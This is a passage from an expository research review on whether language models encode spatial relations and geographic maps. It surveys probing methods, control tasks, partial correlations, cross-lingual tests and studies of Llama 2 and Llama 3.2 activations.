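Most tests of this theory use pictures or videos. Taroni and colleagues applied it to translations of Jules Verne's *Around the World in Eighty Days*. They treated each French preposition in its sentence as the thing to describe, and the English, German or Serbian translator's preposition as the word used to describe it. They found 1,312 spatial prepositions in the French text. A language model matched these to their translations, and 580 had a matching preposition in all three languages.

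They also needed to know how similar the French examples were. Thirty-five colleagues, all native French speakers, sorted 30 of the sentences into piles. To extend these judgements to the other sentences, Taroni and colleagues used XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model from 2020, which represented each preposition in context as 4,096 numbers. They trained a projection that reduced these to five numbers, and they predicted the similarity of two prepositions by multiplying their matching numbers and adding the results.

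On pairs held out from training, the projection's predictions had a rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) of 0.78 with the human judgements, where 1 would mean that both ranked the pairs in the same order. With one dimension the correlation was only 0.26, and with 100 it fell to 0.58, probably because the larger projection fitted chance patterns in the training data. A standard similarity measure applied to the original 4,096 numbers, without training on human judgements, reached 0.08. XLM-RoBERTa's activations therefore contain information about which relations French speakers find similar, but they are not organised mainly by that similarity.

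Taroni and colleagues then measured how far the real translations lay from the optimal frontier. For comparison, they made 30,000 altered versions by shuffling 1%, 5% or 10% of the translated prepositions, and 300,000 entirely random ones. The real translations were closer to the frontier, and the altered versions lay further from it as more prepositions were shuffled.

The paper calls this evidence preliminary. Shuffling is an easy standard to beat, since almost any competent translator would do better than one who put a tenth of the prepositions in the wrong sentences. The sorters could also see the French words, so they may have grouped some sentences together because they contained *dans* ("in"). This would make a translator who consistently used *in* for *dans* look efficient. All four languages are also Indo-European, and translators may copy the structure of the original.

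Studying only prepositions also leaves out much of how languages mark space. Taroni and colleagues discarded more than half of their examples, mainly because at least one translator had expressed the relation without a preposition, as in *I'm home* for *je suis à la maison*. Korean *kkita* is a verb, so such a study would not include it. In 2025, Barend Beekhuizen proposed RUIMTE, a method that finds spatial markers through statistical associations between texts, without first matching individual words. According to Taroni and colleagues, Beekhuizen evaluated it on languages with highly complex word forms, where matching words is difficult.

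Larger collections of translations can also test for broader shared structure. Viechnicki, Eberstadt and Landau, in *Spatial Terms in English Plus Twelve Languages*, look for a division between functional terms, which concern forces, as when one object holds up another, and geometric terms, which concern position. All languages could share such a division even if they shared no list of primitives.

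### Why a shared space does not reveal primitives

The five dimensions in the translation study cannot be read as five primitives, because similarities do not determine which axes to use. Suppose one axis measures containment and another measures support, with an apple in a bowl at (1, 0) and a cup on a table at (0, 1). If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, one new axis measures the difference between containment and support and the other measures their sum, but every similarity stays the same. Taroni and colleagues' projection also has this property, so a different set of five axes would predict the sorting equally well.

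An average of many languages can also produce a space with few dimensions. Li and colleagues used a language model to label scenes in 23 languages, then measured the similarity of two scenes by the share of languages in which both got the same label. The main dimension of the resulting space ran from *on* to *in*. This dimension came from averaging how words are used, even though it looks like a basic spatial contrast.

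Efficient communication and primitives are also compatible. Primitives could explain why people find certain scenes similar, and efficiency could explain where the boundaries between spatial terms fall in each language. Both explanations predict a similar low-dimensional space in several languages or in a language model. Evidence for primitives would therefore have to show that particular directions in the space are special, which researchers can test in a model with causal interventions.

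## What an experiment must show to tell the hypotheses apart

Suppose a researcher collects sentences about things in containers and things on surfaces, trains a linear probe on a model's activations to tell the two apart, and finds that the probe labels 95% of new sentences correctly. The result would look the same whether the model had common components, a language average, separate mechanisms for each language or inherited structure. The probe might also have succeeded for reasons that have little to do with space.

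### How a probe can succeed for the wrong reason

A probe may learn the labels even if the model has not. A linear probe with more weights than examples can usually fit any labels. Even if a researcher labelled the 71 TRPS drawings by tossing a coin, a probe on activations of 4,096 numbers could almost certainly reproduce the labels. Testing the probe on new examples exposes this problem, unless they reuse words from the old ones, in which case the probe may have memorised a label for each word.

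A probe may also get the answer from the words in the prompt. *The apple is in the bowl* contains the word *in*, and most networks pass that information forward whether or not they represent containment. Stopping before the preposition does not solve the problem, because the model has to predict the next word after *the apple is*, so its activation contains information about how likely *in* is. In their criteria for world models, Li and colleagues call one "emergent" only if a function as simple as the probe could not read it from the network's output. A direction that only predicts the word *in* would fail this test.

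Finally, the model may never use the information that the probe finds. Only a causal intervention can rule this out.

### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can achieve by memorising. They studied ELMo, a language model from 2018, using probes that assigned each word one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word occurred, so *dog* might always count as an adverb. ELMo could not have learned these labels from text, so a probe had to recognise each word and memorise its label.

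Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The untrained network in the table uses ELMo's vectors for individual words, but its later layers have random weights.

| Probe | Activations | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | ELMo, first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
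| Linear | ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Linear | Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The neural probe was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real task, but it was much better at memorising, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6, and its accuracy was 97.2%.

In company names such as *Environmental Systems Co.*, the larger probe also often mislabelled words ending in *-s* as plural names. Hewitt and Liang suspect it was combining separate clues that the word was part of a name and that it looked plural. A powerful spatial probe could similarly combine "mentions fruit" and "mentions a bowl" into a containment category that the model does not have.

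The control task should test for the shortcut a probe is most likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B that predict whether patching in an activation from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Patches from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising an activation's position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels only among activations from the same position, and all 50 main probes beat it. In a spatial study, the most likely shortcut is recognising the pair of objects, because apples are usually in bowls and cups are usually on tables, so the researcher could shuffle the labels only among sentences about the same pair.

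A single shuffle can give an unusual result by chance. *Refit the Probe* (2026) used ten shuffles on models from three random starts. On the task of tracking whether a count was odd or even, the control probes averaged within 0.2 points of 50%, while the real probes scored at least 99.97%.

Low selectivity does not prove that a probe's accuracy comes entirely from what the probe itself learned. The probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task, although other tests had suggested that it was more selective than the probes it was compared with. A high control score may mean that the activations make individual words easy to identify, in which case the score reflects the model as well as the probe.

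### Untrained models and unfamiliar words

A part-of-speech probe reached 96.3% accuracy on the untrained network in the table, less than a point below ELMo's first layer. Random layers still carry information about which word they received, and the word alone usually determines the part of speech. A spatial probe that relied on the word *in* would also work on an untrained model, so running it on one is an easy way to detect this shortcut.

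In *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026) used a task that is harder to solve from individual words. They gave Llama 3.1 8B descriptions of five kinds of structure, including family trees and spatial layouts, such as a ball to the left of a plane and below a shirt. Their probe transforms the model's activations so that the distance between two objects' representations indicates how closely the description connects the objects, and the direction indicates the type of relation.

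To prevent shortcuts, Diego-Simón and colleagues randomised the order of the sentences and of the objects within them. They also ended each description with a list of the objects in a fixed order and took the activations from that list. Objects that were close together in the description were therefore not necessarily close together in the list. At the best layers of the trained model, the probe's distances had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the true ones, and its relation types had correlations of about 0.5 to 0.7. When the model had random weights, the correlations for both distances and relation types were close to zero.

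They then tested the probe on words that were not in its training data. New wordings for the relations reduced its accuracy slightly. New names for the objects reduced it much more, though it stayed well above chance. So part of what the probe had learned was specific to the 13 object names it was trained on. A study that tested only new arrangements of familiar objects would not have shown this.

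*Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (Diera and Scherp, 2026) studied relations between word meanings, such as the relation of *dog* to *animal*, in Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. No word appeared in both the training and test sets. The prompts were neutral, for example asking the model to consider two words together, and unrelated pairs were included as a separate category.

A spatial study can keep words separate in the same way, but it cannot use neutral prompts. *Cup* and *table* have no fixed spatial relation, so the probe would learn where cups usually are. Its sentences need to imply the relation without naming it. *The coin rattled when she shook the jar* implies containment, and *the coin slid off when she tilted the tray* implies support.

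### What an intervention has to change

Diera and Scherp also removed and added sparse autoencoder features and measured how the probe's output changed. This identifies the features that the probe uses but, as they point out, does not show that those features affect the words the model predicts. Diego-Simón and colleagues tested the model's behaviour directly by adding a relation's direction to an activation, which changed how likely the model was to answer a question about the structure correctly.

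An intervention may have no effect because the model stores the same information in more than one place. *Refit the Probe* argues that removing a single direction is not a test of necessity. Diera and Scherp found that models' representation of the relation between a word and a more general one was easy to strengthen but hard to suppress, probably because of such redundancy. After removing a containment direction, a researcher should therefore train a new probe on what remains and repeat the process until no probe succeeds. The researcher should also remove random directions of the same size for comparison, because any large change can make a model's answers worse.

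If a direction in a model's activations represents containment, removing it should impair the model's use of *in*, *into*, *inside* and verbs such as *contain*, but not its use of *on* and *under*. If only the use of *in* changes, the direction probably represents that word rather than containment.

### Colour as a precedent

Researchers can also compare a model's whole layout of meanings with a human one. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues did this for colour in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021). They took 18 common English colour terms and calculated the similarity of each pair in CIELAB, a colour space in which distance corresponds to perceived difference. They then calculated the similarity of the same pairs in the activations of the language models BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. In one version, every colour word appeared in the same 366 sentences, such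 as *the skirt is red*, so that differences in context could not affect the results.

The agreement scores are values of Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two lists of similarities have the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated. With matched sentences, the best layer of the largest BERT model scored 0.24, and the smallest BERT model scored 0.08. Shuffling the colours removed the agreement. fastText, which gives each word a single vector regardless of context, scored 0.23, and the best measure based on simple co-occurrence counts scored 0.17. Much of the agreement therefore did not require a large language model.

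Colour terms that often occur in fixed phrases, such as *Red Army*, matched human perception less well. Spatial words may have the same problem, because people say *in love* and *on time* as well as *in the box* and *on the table*.

A spatial version of this study would have to build the human side of the comparison from a list of primitives or from people's judgements, because space has no equivalent of CIELAB. It would also have to test whether the models' scores and the co-occurrence scores agree with perception for the same reason. Abdou and colleagues reported both sets of scores, which shows only that both agree with perception.

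### Separating primitives from co-occurrence

A partial correlation measures how closely two things are related after accounting for a third. Suppose a researcher describes a set of scenes in sentences and calculates the similarity of every pair of scenes in three ways: from the model's activations (M), from a list of primitives (P) and from word co-occurrence (C). The following correlations are invented:

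- model and primitives: 0.6
- model and co-occurrence: 0.7
- primitives and co-occurrence: 0.8

The 0.6 looks like good evidence for primitives. But the similarities from primitives and co-occurrence are themselves alike, so a model that followed only co-occurrence would still have an expected correlation of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 with the primitives. The partial correlation removes this overlap:

r<sub>MP·C</sub> = (r<sub>MP</sub> − r<sub>MC</sub> r<sub>PC</sub>) / √[(1 − r<sub>MC</sub>²)(1 − r<sub>PC</sub>²)]

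For primitives, accounting for co-occurrence, this gives

(0.6 − 0.7 × 0.8) / √(0.51 × 0.36) = 0.04 / 0.43 ≈ 0.09

For co-occurrence, accounting for primitives, it gives

(0.7 − 0.6 × 0.8) / √(0.64 × 0.36) = 0.22 / 0.48 ≈ 0.46

The 0.09 means the primitives explain almost nothing about the model's similarities beyond what co-occurrence already explains. The researcher can no longer use the original 0.6 as evidence for primitives, but the model might still have them. If people choose words according to containment and support, co-occurrence counts will reflect these relations, and controlling for co-occurrence will remove their effect too.

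The 0.46 means the model follows usage in ways this list of primitives does not capture. A language average would have this effect, but so would a primitive missing from the list, such as tight fit.

Small errors also matter when the two explanations overlap this much. If the correlation between model and primitives were 0.65 instead of 0.6, the partial correlation would rise from 0.09 to 0.21. Choosing scenes where the explanations overlap less would help more. If primitives and co-occurrence correlated at only 0.3, the model's correlations of 0.6 with primitives and 0.7 with co-occurrence would become partial correlations of 0.57 and 0.68, and both explanations would have clear independent support. Researchers should therefore look for scenes that share a primitive but that people describe in different words.

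The 71 TRPS drawings form 2,485 pairs, but each drawing is in 70 of them, so the pairs are not independent. To test whether a result is due to chance, the researcher can instead shuffle the drawings in one set of similarities many times, recalculate the partial correlation each time, and count how often it is at least as large as the real one.

### Testing one language with another

Comparing languages whose categories conflict is a more direct way to test for a language average. In the earlier example, English speakers group the cassette with the apple, while Korean speakers group it with the ring.

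A probe for English *in*, tested on Korean sentences, would reveal little. If it grouped the cassette with the apple, the model might have a shared containment component or an average close to English. Testing in the other direction is more informative. The researcher trains a probe for tight fit on Korean sentences, then tests it on new Korean sentences and on English ones:

- If the probe works well in both languages, they share a component for fit.
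- If it works poorly in both, and the Korean errors follow English categories, the model probably has an average dominated by English.
- If it works in Korean but not in English, the model probably has separate mechanisms.

The researcher should subtract each language's average activation before applying the probe. A model's activations may differ between languages by a constant amount, which could make the probe fail even if the directions are the same. The test should also include unusual combinations, such as a ring lying loosely in a basket. Otherwise the probe might work in both languages because the model has learned that rings usually fit tightly on fingers.

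Patching can test whether a model uses the same mechanism to choose words in Korean and English. The researcher takes an activation from a Korean sentence about a tight fit and inserts it into an English sentence about putting a cork somewhere. If the model has a shared component for fit, words such as *jam* and *snugly* should become more likely, while the choice between *in* and *on* stays about the same. If it uses an average dominated by English, that choice should shift too. If it has separate mechanisms for the two languages, the patch should have no systematic effect on the English words. Patching in an activation from an unrelated Korean sentence would show how much disruption comes from the patch itself.

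### Why the training text has to change

These tests can rule out either an average or separate mechanisms. To tell common components from inherited structure, researchers need to train models on text that lacks the human pattern. Testing more languages, architectures or random starts would not be enough, because every model would still learn from text written by people.

*Mission* (Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2024) provides a template from grammar research. It tested a claim by Noam Chomsky and others that language models learn languages impossible for humans as easily as real ones. The researchers trained GPT-2 small models on altered versions of English text, with five random starts for each version. Some versions had shuffled or reversed sentences. In others, a marker showing whether a verb was singular or plural came four words or four tokens after the verb. Each group of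 altered languages had a control as close to English as possible. In the verb experiment, the control had the same marker immediately after the verb.

The models learned the controls most efficiently. Heavily shuffled text was much harder for them to predict, but moving the verb marker made little difference to their overall accuracy. In a closer test, they predicted the marker itself better when it was next to the verb.

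Kallini and colleagues also ran each model on a sentence with a singular subject and swapped in activations from a matching sentence with a plural subject. In all three verb languages, information about whether the subject was singular or plural stayed at the subject until about the third layer, then moved to the last token before the marker. The models therefore developed the same mechanism for natural and unnatural rules, but they perfected it sooner for the natural one. A spatial study should also record how quickly models learn, since their mechanisms may look alike after training.

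Learning speed is not always a reliable guide. Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, applied a similar method to nine languages and found that GPT-2 learned the real language more easily in only 28 of 54 comparisons, about what chance would produce. For most languages, it did better when two words in each sentence were swapped. They split text into tokens differently from Kallini and colleagues and used different training settings, which they acknowledge could explain the different results. But they argue that a good measure of how easily a model learns should not depend on such details. Their reported computing time also implies only one training run per version.

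Even a consistent preference could have a simple explanation. Kallini and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 favours languages in which words that help predict each other are close together. A network that learned containment quickly might have done so only because the sentences about containment were shorter or used more frequent words.

Both studies altered word order and grammatical markers, but a spatial version would have to alter what words mean. Replacing *in* with an invented word throughout the text would achieve nothing, because the new word would occur in the same contexts. A larger change would be to regroup scenes, so that one invented word covers an apple in a bowl and a ring on a finger, and another covers a cassette in its case and a cup on a table. But a network could still learn about containment, because the rest of the text would mention spills, lids and things falling out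 of bags.

A researcher needs to generate text about two versions of a simulated world. In the first, objects inside a box move with it and disappear from view when it closes. In the second, the same effects follow from an arbitrary set of arrangements that are as common as containment and take as long to describe. If a network is disposed to form a containment component, it should form one from either text, or at least learn the containment pattern from fewer examples. Otherwise, it should learn both patterns equally well.

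### A decisive design

A full experiment could combine these tests as follows:

1. **Choose the scenes.** Write descriptions that imply containment, support and fit without naming them. Include scenes that English and Korean group differently and unusual pairs of objects. Check that the similarities from primitives and from co-occurrence are only weakly correlated.
2. **Vary the mix of languages.** Train small models from scratch on 90%, 50% and 10% English text, with the rest in Korean and the total amount fixed. Use two architectures and five random starts for each. Train other models on the small Korean share alone, to check whether any errors come from a shortage of Korean text.
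3. **Compare and probe the models.** Calculate the partial correlations, then train a probe for fit in Korean and test it in both languages. Include control tasks, untrained models and words that the probe has not met.
4. **Intervene.** Remove the direction for fit found in Korean, train new probes to look for copies, and measure the effect on the words that the model chooses in each language.
5. **Change the world.** Train the same architectures on the natural and arbitrary versions of the simulated text, and record how many examples each needs.

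The hypotheses predict these results:

| Test | Common components | One language average | Separate mechanisms | Inherited structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change from 90% to 10% English | The components stay the same | The cassette moves away from the apple and towards the ring in both languages | Each language keeps its own layout | The components stay the same |
| Train a fit probe in Korean, with 90% English text | It works in both languages | It works poorly in both languages | It works only in Korean | It works in both languages |
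| Remove fit | *Kkita* and English words such as *jam* suffer, but *in* does not | *In* and *on* shift as well | Only Korean suffers | *Kkita* and English words such as *jam* suffer, but *in* does not |
| Use the arbitrary simulated world | Containment still appears, or is easier to learn than the arbitrary pattern | The layout follows the categories in the text | The layout follows the categories in the text | Containment does not appear, and the arbitrary pattern is as easy to learn |

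The probes, patches and partial correlations also work on existing multilingual models, but researchers can't vary the text those models were trained on. Ziv and colleagues needed about an hour of computing per GPT-2 model, so training 30 bilingual models and 20 simulated-world models would take roughly 50 hours, plus time for the Korean-only comparisons. Writing the simulated text would be harder than training the models, because the arbitrary pattern has to be as simple as containment in every respect except the one being tested.

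## Maps of the world recovered from text

Researchers can compare a map recovered from text with the real one because cities have known coordinates, whereas containment has no known correct representation to check against. Psychologists recovered rough maps from newspapers years before large language models existed, so word statistics are enough to produce some spatial structure for cities.

### From word counts to a map

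Writers tend to mention nearby cities in similar contexts. Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, used this tendency to estimate the positions of 50 large US cities from three newspapers of the mid-1990s. Their method, which combines latent semantic analysis with multidimensional scaling, works as follows:

1. Split the articles into paragraphs and count how often each word occurs in each paragraph. For the New York Times, this gave a table of 53,263 words by 35,299 paragraphs.
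2. Weight the counts so that words found everywhere matter less.
3. Compress the table until 300 numbers represent each word. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar numbers, even if they never share a paragraph.
4. Compare each pair of cities using the cosine of the angle between their lists of numbers, which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated.
5. Place the cities on a plane and adjust their positions until the distances between them match the 50 × 50 table of similarities as closely as possible.

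Suppose the similarity is 0.5 between cities A and B, 0.5 between B and C, and 0.25 between A and C. The last step places B between A and C but doesn't determine which end is west, because the mirror image fits equally well. Louwerse and Zwaan therefore had to compare the two axes with real coordinates to find out which was longitude and which was latitude.

They also asked 28 students in Memphis to mark the same cities on a sheet of paper that showed only two axes. The table gives the correlation of each map with the true positions.

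| Source of the map | Longitude | Latitude | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| New York Times | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Los Angeles Times | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Cities within five words of each other, in a trillion words of text | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Students | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.56 |

News stories often begin with a city and its state, so shared state names could have produced the newspaper maps. The larger collection of text in the fourth row addresses this objection because it was more varied and still produced a map, though a weak one.

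The maps also depended on which newspaper the text came from. Maps recovered from the Los Angeles Times had larger errors for western cities than those from the two New York papers, but smaller errors for cities in the Midwest and Northeast.

Recchia and Louwerse (2014), in *Grounding the Ungrounded*, raised the combined correlation above 0.6 for all three newspapers by choosing better settings, such as leaving out the shortest articles. They then supplied the true coordinates of 1,283 other US towns. To locate each of the 50 cities, they took the towns most strongly associated with it in text, dropped outliers and averaged the positions of the rest. The correlation rose to between 0.78 and 0.91, depending on how many towns they used. Researchers supply similar information to a linear probe when they train it on the true coordinates of thousands of places.

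*Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language* reports that co-occurrences of city names in *The Lord of the Rings* and *The Hobbit* predict where the cities are in Middle-earth, even though the places are fictional.

### Language-based maps and people's judgements

Gatti, Marelli and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial Representations Without Spatial Computations*, found a way to tell north from south. They used fastText, which learns its word vectors by predicting which words occur together and has no mechanism designed for space. They defined a city's linguistic latitude as

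cos(city, North) − cos(city, South)

A city's linguistic latitude is the cosine between its vector and the vector for *North*, minus its cosine with *South*. Linguistic longitude uses *East* and *West* in the same way. For 25 European capitals in eight languages, both measures rose loosely with the real coordinates. Real latitude explained 24% of the variation in linguistic latitude, and real longitude explained 10% of that in linguistic longitude.

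Gatti and colleagues then tested whether the errors in these maps resemble people's errors. In one experiment, 43 Italian students saw the names of two Italian cities and chose the more northerly one as fast as they could. The real difference in latitude predicted whether they chose correctly better than the linguistic difference did, explaining 29% of the variation against 23%. The linguistic difference better predicted how quickly they gave correct answers, though it explained only 7% of the variation, against 5% for the real difference.

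In another experiment, 41 students saw a red dot on a blank map of Italy and chose which of two cities it marked. Real positions again predicted accuracy better than linguistic positions did. Gatti and colleagues report that linguistic positions again predicted speed better, but the difference only just passed their threshold, and by their other measure real positions explained slightly more (2% against 1%).

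These results suggest that language plays a small part in how quickly people retrieve locations. They do not show that people learned their distorted maps from text. Writers have mental maps too, so the distortions could have passed from people's minds into the text.

### Coordinates in Llama 2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a map inside Llama 2, a family of open language models from Meta. They ran the names of places through each model and saved the activation at the last token of each name. They then trained a ridge probe, a linear probe with a penalty on large weights. It finds the weights W that minimise

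‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

where A contains the activations, Y contains the true latitudes and longitudes, and λ sets the size of the penalty. They also trained a nonlinear probe, a small neural network with 256 units. The table gives R² on places that the probes had not seen, using activations from 60% of the way through each model. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average position.

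| Places | Number of names | 7B model, linear | 7B model, nonlinear | 70B model, linear | 70B model, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.897 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| United States | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.819 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.204 | 0.359 | 0.312 |

The nonlinear probe added almost nothing, and it did worse for New York. A weighted sum of activation values is therefore enough to recover most of the information about location. Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models have "basic ingredients of a world model".

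They also raised the main objection. Suppose a model has a separate direction for places in each country. A probe could give the direction for Spain a weight of 40 and the one for Sweden a weight of 62, roughly the latitudes of the two countries' centres. The probe would then produce a good world map, although the model would represent only which country each place is in. The geometry would come from the coordinates used to train the probe.

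The test left one country at a time out of the probe's training data. The error for each place was the share of all places whose predicted positions were closer to its true position than its own prediction was. Random guessing would give an average error of 0.5. For the 70B model, the average error was 0.071 when the probe had seen other places in the same country and 0.164 when it had not. For US states the error rose from 0.121 to 0.188, and for New York boroughs from 0.262 to 0.433.

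When a country is left out of a probe's training data, the probe usually puts it in the right direction but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a real map and accept that the model might instead have a hierarchy of regions that do not follow national borders. Shared vocabulary would also explain the result. If text about Belgium resembles text about France and the Netherlands, a probe trained only on those neighbours will put Belgium near them.

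Gurnee and Tegmark also found neurons whose weights resembled the probe's directions, and they set some of these neurons to zero in the 7B model to see which predictions became worse. For one neuron, the worst-affected passages were mostly about tropical climates. For another, many were phrases such as "one of the oldest cities in Europe". The neurons therefore affect the model's output, but they could be affecting its knowledge of climates and continents rather than of coordinates.

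### The same test on word vectors

*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) repeated the analysis on Gurnee and Tegmark's world places with much simpler representations. GloVe and Word2Vec, like fastText, give each word one fixed vector, and Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each name. He also calculated how accurate it would be to guess the average position of each place's true country. The last two columns below show how well each method ordered places within a country.

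| Method | R², latitude | R², longitude | Correlation within countries, latitude | Correlation within countries, longitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Word2Vec | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| Average position of the true country | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows that the membership objection is serious. Knowing only the country gives a higher R² than any Llama 2 probe, including those on the 70B model, so a high R² is weak evidence that a model has a map.

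Word vectors reach about half of the possible R² because vocabulary varies with location. In GloVe, the names of eastern places are closer to British spellings such as *learnt* and *centred*, and the names of western places are closer to *ucla* and *purdue*. *Dengue* is among the words closest to the names of southern places.

Part of Llama 2's advantage comes from working out which place a name refers to. When Barenholtz used vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which separate places that share a name, R² rose to 0.79 for both coordinates. This matched Pythia but not Llama 2, which scored about 0.9 on the same places. Llama 2's median error was 758 km, compared with 2,448 km for the article vectors. The article vectors had one advantage in this comparison, because both they and the place names come from Wikipedia.

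Barenholtz then left out whole continents. Every method did worse than guessing the average position, and Llama 2's typical error in longitude for the Americas was 152 degrees. This is a harder test than leaving out a country, because most of each country's neighbours are missing too. But if the model had a single direction for longitude, a probe trained on the other continents should have worked in the Americas.

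One of his results supports the opposite conclusion. He removed everything in Llama 2's activations that a linear function could predict from a place's country, then trained a new probe on the remainder. Its overall R² was close to zero, as expected, but its correlations within countries were 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, higher than the original probe's. So the activations contain some information about where places are within a country, which the original probe captured poorly. Directions for provinces and smaller regions could explain this as well as a continuous map could.

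Barenholtz does not claim that language models lack a model of the world, and he did not test anything larger than Llama 2 7B or examine causal effects. Other work from 2026 has addressed some of the remaining questions:

- **Whether the probe supplies the map.** Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, avoid training a probe. They subtract the vectors of a few pairs of examples to define an axis, then rank other places along it. This recovers some geographic order from commercial models, and a few pairs cannot supply a separate coordinate for every country. However, Gatti and colleagues had already done something similar with fastText, so word associations could still be the source.
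- **How much an untrained model provides.** In *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), a linear probe predicted the coordinates of Manhattan street intersections with an R² of 0.988. On a model of the same architecture with random weights, it reached 0.534 for latitude and 0.474 for longitude. Training clearly mattered, but about half the variation was readable without it.
- **Which layers are most precise.** *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) finds the most precise locations in later layers. It uses nonlinear probes on models tuned to locate places, so the result may not apply to ordinary models.

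### Why text contains a map

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) offer a mathematical explanation in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. They show that the number of times two words occur together often depends only on the distance between the things they name. For two months, for example, it depends on how many months apart they are. They prove that this symmetry determines the geometry of word vectors, and they find the predicted shapes in large language models too.

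The earlier example of three cities has this symmetry. Suppose we write the similarities between the cities as a table, with 1 for each city compared with itself, and subtract the row and column averages. The direction along which the cities differ most then gives them values in the ratio 1 : 0 : −1, which recovers their order on the line from the similarities alone.

With more places, the main directions are waves of different frequencies. A linear probe can add these waves to approximate longitude across the places it was trained on, but the sum may be badly wrong elsewhere. This could be one reason the probes failed on missing continents. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to many other kinds of symmetry, including one among musical chords.

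Researchers disagree about whether the text has to mention two places together for a model to recover a map. Jones and colleagues, in *Reconstructing Maps from Text*, controlled which city names occurred together and found that traditional word-vector models could not reproduce a map unless the names did, although a model that stores individual examples could. Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned two months, and the geometry of the months remained. They attribute this to a hidden variable that affects many words at once. The variable could be season for months and climate for cities. Climate would also fit the neuron that affected Llama 2's predictions about tropical weather.

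### Where Paris is and what *in* means

Latent semantic analysis and fastText have no component for space, yet both produce rough maps, so a map in Llama 2's activations is not evidence of a spatial primitive. Nor is it evidence of an average of how people talk about space, because English and Korean speakers agree about where Paris is. The two hypotheses make different predictions only where languages group spatial relations differently, as with English *in* and Korean *kkita*.

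Knowing the location of Paris also differs from representing what *in* means. The latitude of Paris is a fact about one city, which a model can store with the city's name. Containment is a relation that can hold between Paris and France, an apple and a bowl, or two objects that the model has never read about together. A model could place Paris at 48.9 degrees north and still fail to infer that a museum in Paris is in France. A person can understand the statement that an unfamiliar town is in an unfamiliar country without knowing where either is.

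Even a direction for places in France may mark only names that people associate with France, rather than containment. To show that it was part of a general containment component, a researcher would need to find the same component in the model's representations of sentences about apples and bowls. Everyday objects are a better test because a cup has no fixed location for a model to memorise. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) tried to decode the positions of such objects.

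## Directions for above, below, left and right

A map needs only a few directions, because down is the reverse of up, and a move up and to the right is the sum of a move up and a move right. Tehenan and colleagues tested whether spatial relations in a language model work the same way. They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta whose activations are vectors of 3,072 numbers.

They define a linear spatial world model as a linear representation of physical space and of how objects are arranged in it. To look for one, they gave the model synthetic sentences about 61 objects in six relations (above, below, left, right, in front and behind) and trained linear probes on its activations. A probe for *above* has one weight for each of the 3,072 numbers, so we can treat it as a vector that points towards "above". If the definition holds, the vectors should satisfy two equations:

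- v(left) = −v(right), and the same for the other pairs of opposites
- v(above and right) = v(above) + v(right), and the same for other combinations

No real model will satisfy these exactly, so the test is how small the angle is between the two sides of each equation.

### Opposites

Left and right pass this test. The cosine between one vector and the reverse of the other is 0.96 in the full space, an angle of about 16 degrees. For front and behind, the cosine is only 0.11, an angle of about 84 degrees, so the model does not seem to have a single front-back axis, at least not one these probes can find.

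Even the result for left and right might not reflect a spatial axis. Each probe has to distinguish its relation from the others. *To the left of* and *to the right of* differ by one word, so sentences with these phrases probably produce similar activations. The probes then have to rely on the few differences, so weights that are positive for *left* will tend to be negative for *right*. Probes for cats and dogs would show the same pattern if the other categories were cars and boats, although a cat is not the opposite of a dog. *In front of* and *behind* have no words in common, so a probe could detect each of them separately. A researcher could test this explanation with phrases that are worded alike but are not opposites, such as *to the left of* and *to the north of*.

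It is also hard to explain why left and right come out so well if the model learned its axes from something like a human set of spatial primitives. Verticality is on most lists of these primitives, but left and right are not on the lists that McDonough and colleagues collected.

### Adding two relations

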